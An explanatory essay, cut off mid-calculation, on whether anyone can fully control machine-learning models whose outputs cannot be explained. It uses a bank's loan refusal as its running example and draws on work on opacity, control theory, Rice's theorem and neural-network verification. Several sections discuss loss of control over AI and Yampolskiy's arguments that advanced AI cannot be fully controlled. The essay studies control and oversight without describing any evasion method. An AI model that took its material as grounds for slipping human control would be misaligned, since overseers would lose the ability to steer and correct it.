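# Can anyone have complete control over machine-learning systems whose outputs cannot be explained?

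## What does it mean to say that no one can explain a model's output?

In machine learning, an automatic procedure uses examples to set the numbers that determine what a computer program does. The finished program is called a model, and the numbers are its weights. Banks use models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. The people who build a model choose its general layout and the examples, but they do not write the rules it uses to turn an input into an output, and often they cannot say what those rules are.

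One argument is that a person can completely control something only if they know why it does what it does, and since nobody knows this about modern models, nobody completely controls them. This argument depends on the claim that nobody knows why, which could mean that a bank is keeping a secret, that a customer cannot read code, that engineers have looked and so far failed to find out, or that no human being could ever find out. These problems do not all affect control in the same way.

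### How training sets the weights

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. For each past borrower, it has a row of numbers (income, debts, years at the current address and so on) and a label, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. Its engineers choose a neural network, a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The last unit's output is the estimated risk of default.

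Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the standard procedure for finding the weights. The weights start at values that are usually random, so the first estimates are worthless. A loss function measures how far each estimate lies from the true label. One common choice is the squared loss,

L = (y − f(x))²

where x is the borrower's row of numbers, f(x) the estimate and y the label. A learning algorithm then changes the weights step by step so that the average loss over the examples falls. Most such algorithms use gradient descent: for each weight w, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if w rose slightly, and moves w a small distance the other way,

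new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η, the learning rate, fixing the size of the step.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, with f(x) = w·x, x = 2 and w = 0.15, so the estimate is 0.30. The borrower defaulted, so y = 1 and the loss is 0.49. The slope of the loss is −2.8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 0.29, the estimate rises to 0.58, and the loss drops to about 0.18. Real training adjusts millions of weights at once in this way, over many borrowers. The engineers then try the model on a test set of borrowers whose records were not used in training. If it does well, the bank adopts it. Otherwise, the engineers change settings such as the learning rate and train again.

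The weight of 0.29 was left by a series of small corrections, not chosen by anyone, and in a full-sized network each correction depended on the values of the other weights at that moment. This is why reading the weights tells a person so little. In a program that someone wrote by hand, the reason for a line such as "refuse if debts exceed 40% of income" is clear from reading it. A weight of 0.29 between two units of the network has no meaning by itself. Its effect on the estimate depends on the units before and after it, and those units need not correspond to anything a loan officer has a word for. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning from the algorithm that the learning produces. Engineers know the first thoroughly because people designed it, but they lack that knowledge of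 the second, which is the procedure that makes the decisions.

### One refusal and two kinds of answer

Suppose Dana applies for a loan. The model's estimate of her risk is 0.31, which is above the bank's cut-off of 0.25, so the bank turns her down and she asks why.

The bank can give Dana the mechanism, the chain of calculations that led from her details to the estimate. For a network with ten million weights, at fifty multiplications a page, the printout would run to 200,000 pages. Every line would be correct and a second computer could check it, but the printout would not state the rationale, which is what Dana wants. A rationale gives the considerations that led to the output, in a form that lets a person judge whether they were good ones. "Your debts are high for your income" would be a rationale, and Dana could dispute the figure. "You live in a district where many past borrowers defaulted"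 would be another, and she might well call it unfair.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) traces the worry about unexplained outputs to the need for justification. People who ask why a credit card application was rejected want "a justification in terms of reasons", not just causes, because the decision may rest on the wrong criteria, such as a bias against foreigners. Müller adds that the people who use a model, rather than the model itself, must be able to justify the decisions they base on it. In this case that means the bank, though how far European law obliges a bank to explain such a decision is disputed.

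The bank could always send Dana a letter citing "insufficient income", but that would be a faithful explanation only if her income really drove the estimate. A plausible explanation can be false even when the output is right. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes errors known as shortcuts, in which a network sorts medical images into cancer and no cancer with high accuracy by using non-medical information left in the images by mistake. A doctor who gave a sensible medical reason for such an output would be explaining it incorrectly. A loan model could also pass its test set by relying on irrelevant information.

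### The objection that nothing is hidden

Several writers reject the common description of a neural network as a "black box", a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose insides are not. Robin Hill writes in *Bigger than a Blackbox* (2023) that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and that the network is a white box full of arithmetic, whose results people cannot fit into familiar concepts. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who argue in an essay that AI is easy to control, also call AI systems white boxes and contrast them with human brains.

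This is correct as a statement about access. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, rejects their optimism but grants that whoever trains a large language model, which produces text, can view and adjust any of its billions of weights, while no neuroscientist can do the same even with a mouse's brain. This access is useful because the bank's engineers can rerun Dana's application with a higher income as often as they like and see how the estimate changes, and earlier runs don't affect later ones.

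*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues for the objection more carefully, using four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. On the best known, a person explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. If one of those laws is replaced with a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail it, the deduction becomes longer and harder to follow, but it is still valid. The paper reaches the same result for the other three accounts, including one that explains a phenomenon by listing the parts and activities that bring it about. It concludes that complexity never makes a network's output less explainable, but does make the explanation harder to understand. It uses the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

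Their point about the word is sound, but the difficulty remains. On this view, the bank has explained the refusal once it hands over the printout, even though neither Dana nor the bank's own manager can do anything with it. Someone can see every part of a system and still not know which facts about the parts answer the question. Byrnes gives the example of a language model that reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt. Researchers might need decades to find a satisfying answer to why it did not output "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air could probably find the cause quickly. That was a guess made in 2023, and progress in interpretability, the research that tries to recover a mechanism or rationale from a model's internal activity, could shorten the wait. But the contrast with the aeroplane does not depend on the exact number of years.

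Hill also asks why a network should sort the world by human features at all, a challenge that is harder to dismiss. An image classifier that recognises dogs need not contain a unit for "wet nose". Past Western societies explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but anyone would be astonished to find units for those in a network. People also recognise dogs without being able to say accurately which features they used.

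This is a fair warning to anyone who goes looking for a unit labelled "debt". Dana's question still stands, though, because her demand for familiar concepts never depended on a theory about networks. She, the bank and the courts have no other concepts for judging whether a refusal is fair. If the considerations behind the estimate can't be translated into familiar concepts, no one can tell whether those considerations were good, and the bank's position is worse than Hill's remark suggests. The comparison with people has some force. Müller concedes that human powers of self-explanation are "not too impressive", and he notes the charge that critics hold machines to a double standard. That may be a reason to accept less from a model, but Dana still doesn't know why she was refused.

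### Opaque to whom?

An output is opaque to a person who cannot learn the rationale for it. Opacity is always relative to a person and a time. Much of the literature consists of attempts to classify cases of opacity by who cannot learn the rationale and what prevents them.

Jenna Burrell proposed one such division in 2016. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes it as a division by source, and opacity can have any of three. The first is secrecy. The bank knows that Dana's district counted heavily against her but will not say so, which keeps the reason from Dana and perhaps the regulator, and leaves room for deliberate deception. The second is lack of skill. Even if the bank published its code, Dana could not read it, though an expert she hired could. The third is the scale and form of the calculation, because mathematical optimisation over very many variables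 does not match the way people reason. In this case, the bank's own engineers understand the rationale no better than Dana does.

The division was meant to match remedies to causes, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. Disclosure remedies secrecy, but it does little for a customer without training and nothing for the engineers, who already have the weights. The causes overlap more than the division suggests, however. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that whoever picks the algorithm controls how opaque it will be, and that picking an explainable one often reduces performance only slightly. A bank that runs a vast network where a short list of rules would have done nearly as well has chosen not to know how its decisions are made. That choice may suit the bank, since opacity helps decision-makers avoid accountability, so its claim that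 the mathematics is too complicated to explain needs checking.

Müller sorts cases of opacity by how far the ignorance extends. In shallow opacity, only the people affected by a decision are ignorant of the reasons for it. The bank tells Dana that "the system has decided", though it could find out the reasons if it wished. In standard opacity, the usual meaning of "black box", the experts do not know either. In deep opacity, no expert could ever overcome the ignorance. Müller's example of this is the information latent in a set of data, rather than a network's reasoning. Suppose the bank removes the names from its loan records and promises that nobody can identify a borrower from them. No analyst can guarantee this, because a future method, or a second set of data combined with the first, might reveal what today's methods do not. This is a good argument about privacy, but it does not show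 that a network's rationale can never be known. Müller's text supports both answers to that question: he describes standard opacity as a limit on what experts can know "even after research", and a page later he allows for cases that an expert can overcome.

The strictest definition in the field is older and comes from the study of computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t whenever X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" in it. The opacity is *essential* when it is "impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know" every such element. By this standard one unknown element is enough, and the relevant limits are human ones, such as short lives and slow arithmetic. Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque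 because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Ratti reports that Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks, whose internal representations are implicit and distributed, so finding out what they refer to takes further inference.

Creel disputes the emphasis on speed. The simplest sum on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards. Size is a real obstacle, since checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime. Even a person with unlimited time, however, might trace every step and still not see how the steps together produce the result. Creel therefore separates three things that a person might know about a computation:

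- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm. For the loan model it would mean knowing the general rule by which applications become estimates.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. It would reveal that a clerk had typed Dana's income with a digit missing.

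Any of these can be present without the others. Creel's example of a fault that only run transparency exposes is the risk score that courts use to predict reoffending. If the police arrest one racial group more readily for the same conduct, a score built on past arrests will be biased too, and reading the code will not reveal it. Her conclusion about neural networks is the most useful one for Dana's case. An engineer who has the weights and the input can trace the response of each unit, at least in a smaller network, and in that sense knows how the code works. But the engineer lacks functional transparency, because nobody can say what rule the network has learned or how much each unit contributed to the result.

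### Not yet, or never?

Whether the loan model is essentially opaque under Humphreys's definition depends on which of its elements are "epistemically relevant". He allows that this varies. One mathematician treats a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another considers it too trivial to mention. If every multiplication counts, the model is essentially opaque to all human beings and always will be, but if the question is only why the bank refused Dana, most of the multiplications may not matter.

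Complete detail about a system can fail to inform. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. Yet physicists do have these concepts, and they use them without following a single molecule. A network might have a comparable higher-level description that no one has found, or it might have none. An explanation can also be partial. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, defends the view that opacity comes in degrees. A bank that knew the two main factors in a refusal, and was unsure of the rest, would be better placed than one that knew nothing.

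*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because a competent person lacks the time to examine so many connections, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no human is in a position to understand them. It classifies virtually all models trained on large datasets as both. But one reason it gives for opacity in principle is that the relevant mathematics may not "(yet)" be known, and research sometimes fills such gaps. Another is that a system may rewrite its own program while in use and leave no certain record of what ran, but engineers could design the system not to rewrite itself or to keep a record.

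Stein and Raidl make a better case that the opacity is permanent, but their question is why training arrives at the weights it does. They compare training to a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny shift decides which side it falls on. Slightly different starting weights can send training down a different path, each update affects the next, and the outcome is sensitive to the examples. These properties are part of how networks learn, so removing them would change the learning itself, and some of the opacity may therefore be irreducible. The designers may not understand the process even though they have full access to it. Why the loan model's weights yield 0.31 for Dana is a separate question, which researchers can study on the finished model, although Stein and Raidl expect that progress in explaining how the weights arose would help answer it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026)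 credits Boge with a similar distinction between how a network learns and what it has learned.

None of these arguments proves that humans can never know the rationale for a given output. Hill's suspicion that networks may use features foreign to human thought would come closest if it turned out to be true of a particular model, but that has to be checked for each model. The evidence does support the claim that, for many outputs of large models, no one can currently state the rationale, including the people who built the model. If complete control requires knowing why a model produced an output, that is enough to argue that no one completely controls such models now. Arguing that no one ever could would require proof that the rationale will always remain unknown, and nobody has supplied one.

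## What would complete control over a model be?

People say that a driver controls a car and that a minister controls a budget, though neither gets the result they want every time. The claim that nobody completely controls a modern model needs a stricter definition. Let X be the set of inputs that the model could meet, f(x) its output for an input x, and S(x) the set of outputs that are acceptable for that input. A controller, who may be a person or an organisation, has *complete control* over the model if

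for every x in X, the controller can ensure that f(x) is in S(x).

For the loan model, X contains every application that the bank's form accepts, including those from people unlike any past borrower. Suppose the bank's only rule is that an applicant with no debts and an income above £100,000 must get an estimate below the cut-off of 0.25. For those applicants, S(x) is the set of numbers below 0.25, and for everyone else any estimate is allowed. The bank has complete control, as far as this rule goes, if it can guarantee that the model will never turn down an applicant whom the rule covers. Ten years without a mistake would not guarantee this, because the bank may have been lucky in who applied.

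How hard this is depends on S(x). In many networks the last unit restricts its result to the range from 0 to 1, so engineers can guarantee, without looking at the weights, that the estimate will lie in that range. If the bank required nothing more, it would already have complete control. It is much harder to guarantee that the estimate is accurate and fair, partly because nobody can write that requirement down exactly, and a guarantee can cover only the part of acceptability that someone has defined. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that anyone who could define precisely which pictures show a dog would probably not need a network to find them. Narrower requirements, such as that a loan decision must not depend on gender or ethnicity, are easier to define.

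### Weaker kinds of control

Suppose the guarantee covers most inputs instead of all of them. If a bank handles 100,000 applications a year and the guarantee covers 99.9% of them, it should expect about 100 unacceptable estimates a year. The bank may be able to tolerate those errors if they occur at random. But a fraudster who discovers which applications fool the model will submit only those, and the error rate could then rise far above 0.1%.

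A different concession is to replace the guarantee with a probability. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer one time and an unacceptable one the next. Even for a single known input, the controller can then promise only that f(x) will be in S(x) with some probability, such as 0.999.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, express both concessions mathematically. They use control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems, to treat a conversation as a process that the user steers with prompts. A model is controllable over a set of outputs if, from every opening prompt, some series of further prompts leads to each output in the set. They then let a proportion α of the openings fail, and ignore outputs that turn up too rarely. In their example, a user asks for sentences of length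 1 to 10 after one of four openings. If the user can get each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from only three of the four openings, the model is controllable over those lengths at α = 0.25, but over none of them at α = 0.

They also work out how many openings a tester must sample:

k ≥ log(ε·δ) / log(1 − α)

where ε is the error that the tester tolerates in the result and δ the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the tester needs 51 openings for α = 0.1, 528 for α = 0.01 and 5,296 for α = 0.001. As α approaches zero, k grows without limit. Sampling of this kind can support a claim about 99.9% of openings, but it never reaches "every".

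Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories of a given formality and, after each attempt, told the model how far off it was. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the three was fully controllable within five turns, even at α = 0.1. With five examples, two of them were. The corrections often made the models overshoot. A larger model with 14 billion weights still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for picking at random. These models are small by current standards, and the results apply only to the tasks tested, but those tasks were simple. A model that is controllable in this sense may still not be obedient, because the output only has to follow from some request, even one a user would not naturally make.

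The power to stop a model is weaker than the power to direct it. Formally, it adds the output "no decision" to every S(x), so the bank can satisfy the definition by switching the model off. This is useful only where stopping is acceptable. It is acceptable at the bank, where a clerk can take over Dana's file, but not in a car in the fast lane, which nobody can take over once it has stopped. Someone also has to notice in time that there is a reason to stop.

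### Yampolskiy's car and Chin's delivery company

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control using the example of a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop.

- Under *explicit control* the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under *implicit control* it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
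- Under *aligned control* it drives to a rest stop, because its software infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet.
- Under *delegated control* it does not wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because its software has worked out that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

In the definition above, the types differ in who decides what belongs in S(x). Under explicit control the passenger's words determine it, and under delegated control the machine decides. Yampolskiy finds both unacceptable, because a machine that follows orders literally will also follow foolish and malicious ones, and a machine that chooses for people takes control away from them. He treats the two middle types as trade-offs that guarantee neither safety nor control, and concludes that humanity "is either protected or respected, but not both."

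Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, adopt the four types but consider them from the developer's side. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They distinguish control from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. A system with the wrong objectives may still be under control if its safeguards are strong enough.

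According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), an organisation is in control if it can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It does not control outcomes that are inevitable, like the sunrise, or that depend on luck, like a lottery win.

They give four requirements. To meet them, the bank must be able to set and revise goals, such as keeping defaults below 3% of its loans. It needs a working control loop, in which it counts defaults, decides whether the cut-off is too generous, changes it and counts again. It needs requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to cope with whatever the economy does. Finally, the goals of its parts must fit its own, or staff who earn a bonus for each approval will undermine the policy.

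Chin and colleagues accept that, on this account, the bank can control its default rate even though nobody there can explain why Dana's estimate was 0.31. Their delivery company gets parcels to customers on time without steering any of its trucks, and a shepherd can move a flock without directing each sheep. This is a realistic picture of how organisations work, and it suits them better than Yampolskiy's passenger and car. But it does little to help Dana, because complete control covers every output, including her refusal. The bank could meet its target while refusing thousands of reliable borrowers for bad reasons. Chin and colleagues also let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as "reliably" achieving it, so a bank could gain control just by lowering its standard for reliability.

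### Who is the controller?

Chin and colleagues treat control as always relative to who holds it and at what level. Suppose a software firm trained the loan model and sold it to the bank, a loan officer enters the applications, and a state regulator supervises the bank. Each of them controls something different.

| | Can decide | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the software firm) | The model's layout, its training examples and so, indirectly, its weights | Which applicants the bank assesses with it, and what follows from an estimate |
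| Deployer (the bank) | The cut-off, which applications go to the model, and when to switch it off | The weights, if the firm keeps them to itself |
| User (the loan officer) | What to type in and, if the bank allows it, whether to follow the estimate | The cut-off and the model |
| State (the regulator) | What the law counts as acceptable, and the penalties | Any particular estimate |

None of the four has complete control alone. The firm might guarantee that estimates ignore ethnicity, but the bank might then use the model on small businesses, which nobody designed it for. The stronger claim that *no one* has complete control means that even if all four pooled their powers, they could not guarantee an acceptable output for every application.

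People who share complete control would also have to agree on which outputs are acceptable. If no output for an applicant is acceptable to both the regulator and the bank, at most one of them can get an output it accepts. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about the public: "If a random user is allowed to control AI you are not controlling it." He argues that either malicious people can direct the machine, which is dangerous, or it is secured against them, in which case everyone else has lost some control too. This is a good reason to think that people who disagree cannot all have complete control of the same machine. It does not rule out complete control by one firm that locks everyone else out, although that may be undesirable for other reasons.

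### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy argues that complete control of advanced AI is impossible without giving up safety. He considers a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he chooses as the hardest case. He concedes that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a person could check the program's move in each one.

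His argument against explicit control is a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". Suppose someone gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. Either way, it is not following orders, so explicit control fails.

This paradox shows very little. No response to that one input is acceptable, so S(x) is empty and nobody can ensure that the output lies in it. The same holds for a soldier, a well-trained dog, or a machine whose makers understand its every calculation, so the paradox has nothing to do with intelligence or opacity. It also depends on reading the order as referring to itself. If the passenger says "stop" and then "disobey that", the car can comply by driving on. A designer can deal with the self-referring order by having the machine report that it makes no sense, as it could for an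 order nobody could carry out, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". Yampolskiy distinguishes the two because obeying his order is what produces the disobedience. That difference is real, but the same solution works for both. The paradox therefore does not rule out complete control over every order that makes sense.

Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is more serious. A machine that pursued what people would want if they were wiser might serve the wishes of people very unlike those alive today, who would then be neither safe nor in charge. But this is an objection to handing over the choice of S(x) altogether. Yampolskiy offers no separate proof that implicit and aligned control fail. He places them between the two extremes and infers that they share some of the defects of each. That may be true of a superintelligence, whose makers could not foresee all it might do, but it does not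 follow from the failure of the extremes, because an intermediate form of control could avoid the defects of both.

### What Rice's theorem proves

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from thirteen fields, among them economics and physics. The result most relevant to models comes from computer science. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioral property. The theorem covers any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their code is written, and that some programs have and others lack.

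To prove this, suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never approves a bankrupt applicant". For any program A, we could write a program T that first runs A and then approves everybody. If A eventually stops, T will approve bankrupt applicants. If A runs for ever, T never reaches the approval step and approves no one. The checker's answer for T would therefore reveal whether A stops. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

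Yampolskiy concludes that no one can automatically test proposed AI systems for safety. The standard reply, which he quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that engineers do not have to judge an arbitrary machine from outer space, because they can design a particular one with the properties they want. Yampolskiy grants this in theory but doubts that it will happen. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference drew over 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, they would have about a 9% chance of building the first human-level AI, which leaves a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary one.

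Attendance at a workshop is weak evidence for a probability. A more serious problem is that the calculation rests on a misreading of "arbitrary" in Rice's theorem, which means that one checker must work for every program anyone could write. A careless firm still produces one particular program, with a known layout and known weights, and the theorem does not rule out proving a given property of that program.

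The loan model is also much simpler than programs in general. It has a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. Bollig proves that for a large class of such networks a computer can settle many "for every input" questions. In these networks the simple function in each unit either leaves the weighted sum unchanged or replaces negative sums with zero, a choice known as ReLU. If z is the weighted sum and y the unit's output, then a ReLU unit amounts to the statement

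(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

Together, the statements for all the units describe the network exactly in a formal language of sums and comparisons. Logicians have long had a procedure for deciding whether any given sentence in that language is true. One such sentence is "any two applicants who differ only in gender and ethnicity get the same decision".

A proof can cover infinitely many possible applicants, including those nobody has tested. Suppose a network has a single ReLU unit, h = max(0, debt − 0.5 × income), with both amounts in units of £100,000, and its estimate is 0.4 × h. The bank wants to guarantee that it never refuses anyone whose debts are at most half their income. For all such people, debt − 0.5 × income is zero or less, so h and the estimate are both zero, and the bank approves the loan.

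Larger networks are hard to check because they have so many cases. Each ReLU unit can be in one of two states, so a network with 100 of them can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) combinations of states. Good methods avoid checking most of these, but Bollig warns that networks can have millions of weights and that any useful method has to work at that scale.

Results for other designs depend on whether the input's length is limited. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves that Rice's theorem does hold for idealised recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and can take sequences of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied an idealised form of the transformer, the design behind current language models. They proved that no general procedure can determine whether some input leads such a network to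 a given output. A procedure does exist if the input has a maximum length, or if the network stores each value with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do.

So a computer could in principle answer the question for a real model, but in practice this may be infeasible. Sälzer and colleagues also proved that with fixed-width numbers, the time needed in the worst case must grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Trying every input is infeasible too, because for a language model that accepts 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits. And if a model can write to and read from an external memory of unlimited size, Rice's theorem may apply again to the combined system.

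### The argument in premises

The argument from unexplained outputs can now be set out in full:

1. Someone completely controls a model only if they can ensure an acceptable output for every input it could meet.
2. They can ensure this only if they know why the model produces the outputs it does.
3. For many outputs of large models, nobody knows why.
4. Therefore nobody completely controls large models.

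The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is the definition, and premise 3 is well supported for now, though research could change that. Premise 2 is doubtful. A computer that works through the cases of a ReLU network can prove that the bank's decisions never depend on ethnicity, and the bank can rely on the proof without knowing what the estimates do depend on. A defender of premise 2 could answer that such proofs cover only the properties people can define, and that the largest models are too big for them. Both points are fair and support the conclusion, but the lack of control then comes from the size of the model and the vagueness of "acceptable", rather than from ignorance of the model's reasons.

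The conclusion also applies to things other than models. Chin and colleagues hold that no person or organisation ever has "absolute control" of anything worth controlling. Nobody can be certain of reaching a goal, any control loop can break down, no system has a response to every disturbance, and large undertakings depend on people with goals of their own. An airline cannot guarantee a safe landing for every combination of weather and mechanical fault, and a health minister cannot ensure that every nurse gives the right dose. Before the bank bought its model, its manager could not guarantee that each loan officer would judge each applicant fairly, and could not inspect an officer's thinking. But the manager could ask an officer for reasons, check them against the file, and overrule the decision.

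## How far is an unexplained output like a stage magic trick?

People who cannot say why a machine produced an output often call it magic. If they mean stage magic, someone may control the output completely even though nobody else can explain it, just as a conjuror controls a trick that baffles the audience. That depends on whether anyone knows how the model produced the output, as the conjuror knows how the trick works.

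### From ELIZA to "enchanted determinism"

In *ELIZA*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. It scanned each sentence for keywords and compared it with templates, such as "you", then any number of words, then "me". In "It seems that you hate me", this template picked out "hate", and a second rule put that word into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". Users read a purpose into such replies, as a patient does when a psychiatrist answers a remark about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats". Weizenbaum pointed out that the assumption of a purpose comes from the speaker.

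Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program like ELIZA in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that". This was true of ELIZA because a person had written its rules, and each was simple. Explaining how a neural network learns does not have the same effect, because a reader who understands gradient descent still cannot say why Dana's estimate was 0.31, and neither can the people who trained the model.

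In the 1960s the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) applies this to chatbots, which fulfil requests without any explanation of how. Clarke's law describes an observer's ignorance. A radio might seem magical to someone who had never heard of electricity, but an engineer could explain it. With a large model, the engineer often cannot explain the output either. Engineers can still retrain a faulty model, so American Scientist goes too far when it adds that nobody can repair a technology they do not understand. But without an explanation, it is hard for them to be sure that the fault has gone.

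Experts use the language of magic too. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) quotes Stuart Russell as saying that the success of deep learning (training networks with many layers) was "still a kind of magic". It also quotes two Google researchers, one who complained of "folklore and magic spells" in the field and another who compared the field to alchemy. The blog Making Science Public (2026) found developers still talking of "spellcasting" and "invoking", and concluded that companies put wands and sparkles on AI products as a deliberate strategy.

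Campolo and Crawford use "enchanted determinism" to describe talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet accurate about who people are and what they will do. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's view that modern people had stopped believing in mysterious forces because they thought they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, but its results still surprise the people who set it up.

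Campolo and Crawford's first example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves left Lee "speechless", and a reporter called it beautiful. They reply that the program had learned from a huge collection of past games and was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale no human player could match. This is a good answer to talk of genius, but it does not explain the move, because the same description fits every other move AlphaGo made, including the bad ones.

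### Oracles on a cargo ship

Larsson and Viktorelius (2022) argue in *Reducing the contingency of the world* that most writers on technology misunderstand magic. They studied a project to build a machine-learning system that predicts how a cargo ship will behave in given weather, so that the crew can save fuel and still arrive on time. One developer described the system to customers as "automagic" and a "crystal ball". A manager disliked such talk because customers who saw the system as "hocus pocus" expected too much of it. Both took "magic" to mean something that works perfectly and without effort.

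Anthropologists who have studied real magical practices report that rituals are often expensive, that practitioners know they sometimes fail, and that an oracle's message usually needs a specialist to interpret it. Similarly, the team behind the ship system put a lot of work into choosing and cleaning data. The data experts knew little about ships, and the system's estimates often contradicted the crew's experience, so someone had to translate between the two. When a prediction failed, nobody concluded that the whole method was worthless. People sometimes blamed the model's design and sometimes the crew's use of the tool, much as a diviner might blame a badly performed ritual.

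Larsson and Viktorelius accept that people can evaluate the system's predictions systematically and explain many of its errors scientifically, and they do not claim that it was as arbitrary as an oracle. This difference matters more for control than the similarities do, because a shipowner can compare predicted arrival times with actual ones and stop using a system that does badly.

The comparison also extends to divination, whose practitioners may sincerely believe in it, whereas a stage magician knows that the trick is a trick. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Explaining the "Magic" of Consciousness* (2003), repeats a joke by the writer Lee Siegel. When Siegel says he is writing a book on magic, people ask whether it is about real magic, by which they mean miracles. He has to say no, because it is about conjuring, the only kind of magic that anyone can actually do. A conjuring trick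 always has a method that somebody knows.

### The parts of a trick

In the French Drop, a magician seems to pass a coin from the left hand to the right but keeps it hidden in the left. In *Beyond the Spell*, Icard and Fervari (2024) use this trick to analyse misdirection. They explain that magicians divide a trick into a method, which is what the performer really does, and an effect, which is what the method leads the spectators to believe. The method, the effect, the performer and the audience each have a rough counterpart in Dana's case.

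| Part | French Drop | Dana's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Magician | The performer | The software firm that trained the model, or the bank that uses it |
| Method | Hiding the coin while pretending to pass it | The calculations that turn her application into 0.31 |
| Effect | The coin seems to be in the right hand | The estimate and the refusal |
| Audience | The spectators | Dana and perhaps the regulator |

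An unexplained output differs from a magic trick because the magician knows where the coin is, whereas the firm's engineers do not know why the model refused Dana. Although they built it, they are in much the same position as the audience.

Opaque AI also differs from a magic trick in two smaller ways. First, Icard and Fervari define misdirection as intentional, and Turchi (2024), who makes the same comparison, notes that a magician means to deceive, but a network can be impossible to explain even when nobody is hiding anything. Second, the effect of a trick is false, since the coin never moves, whereas the model really calculates an estimate, which may be accurate. ELIZA was closer to a conjuring trick in this respect, because it only seemed to understand its users.

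A model that its owner keeps secret is much more like a magic trick. Suppose the firm's "AI" is really a list of six rules that the firm refuses to show anyone. The firm knows the method and profits from the bank's and Dana's ignorance of it. It may even have complete control of the model, since six rules are few enough to check. The fact that a system's outputs baffle outsiders is therefore no evidence that the system is out of control. A regulator faced with an unexplained output should first find out whether anybody knows the method.

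### A thought experiment about a card box

Suppose a performer called Iris inherits a box from her aunt, who left no instructions. A spectator picks a card, shows it to the audience, returns it to the deck and puts the deck in the box. The box then pushes out one card. In 1,000 trials at home, it pushed out the chosen card 999 times. Iris has opened the box and can see all of its thousands of tiny gears, but she still does not know how it works.

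She can promise that the box usually works, and she can put a rough number on it as long as her shows resemble the trials. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others, the chance of getting through a tour of 200 shows without a failure is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82,

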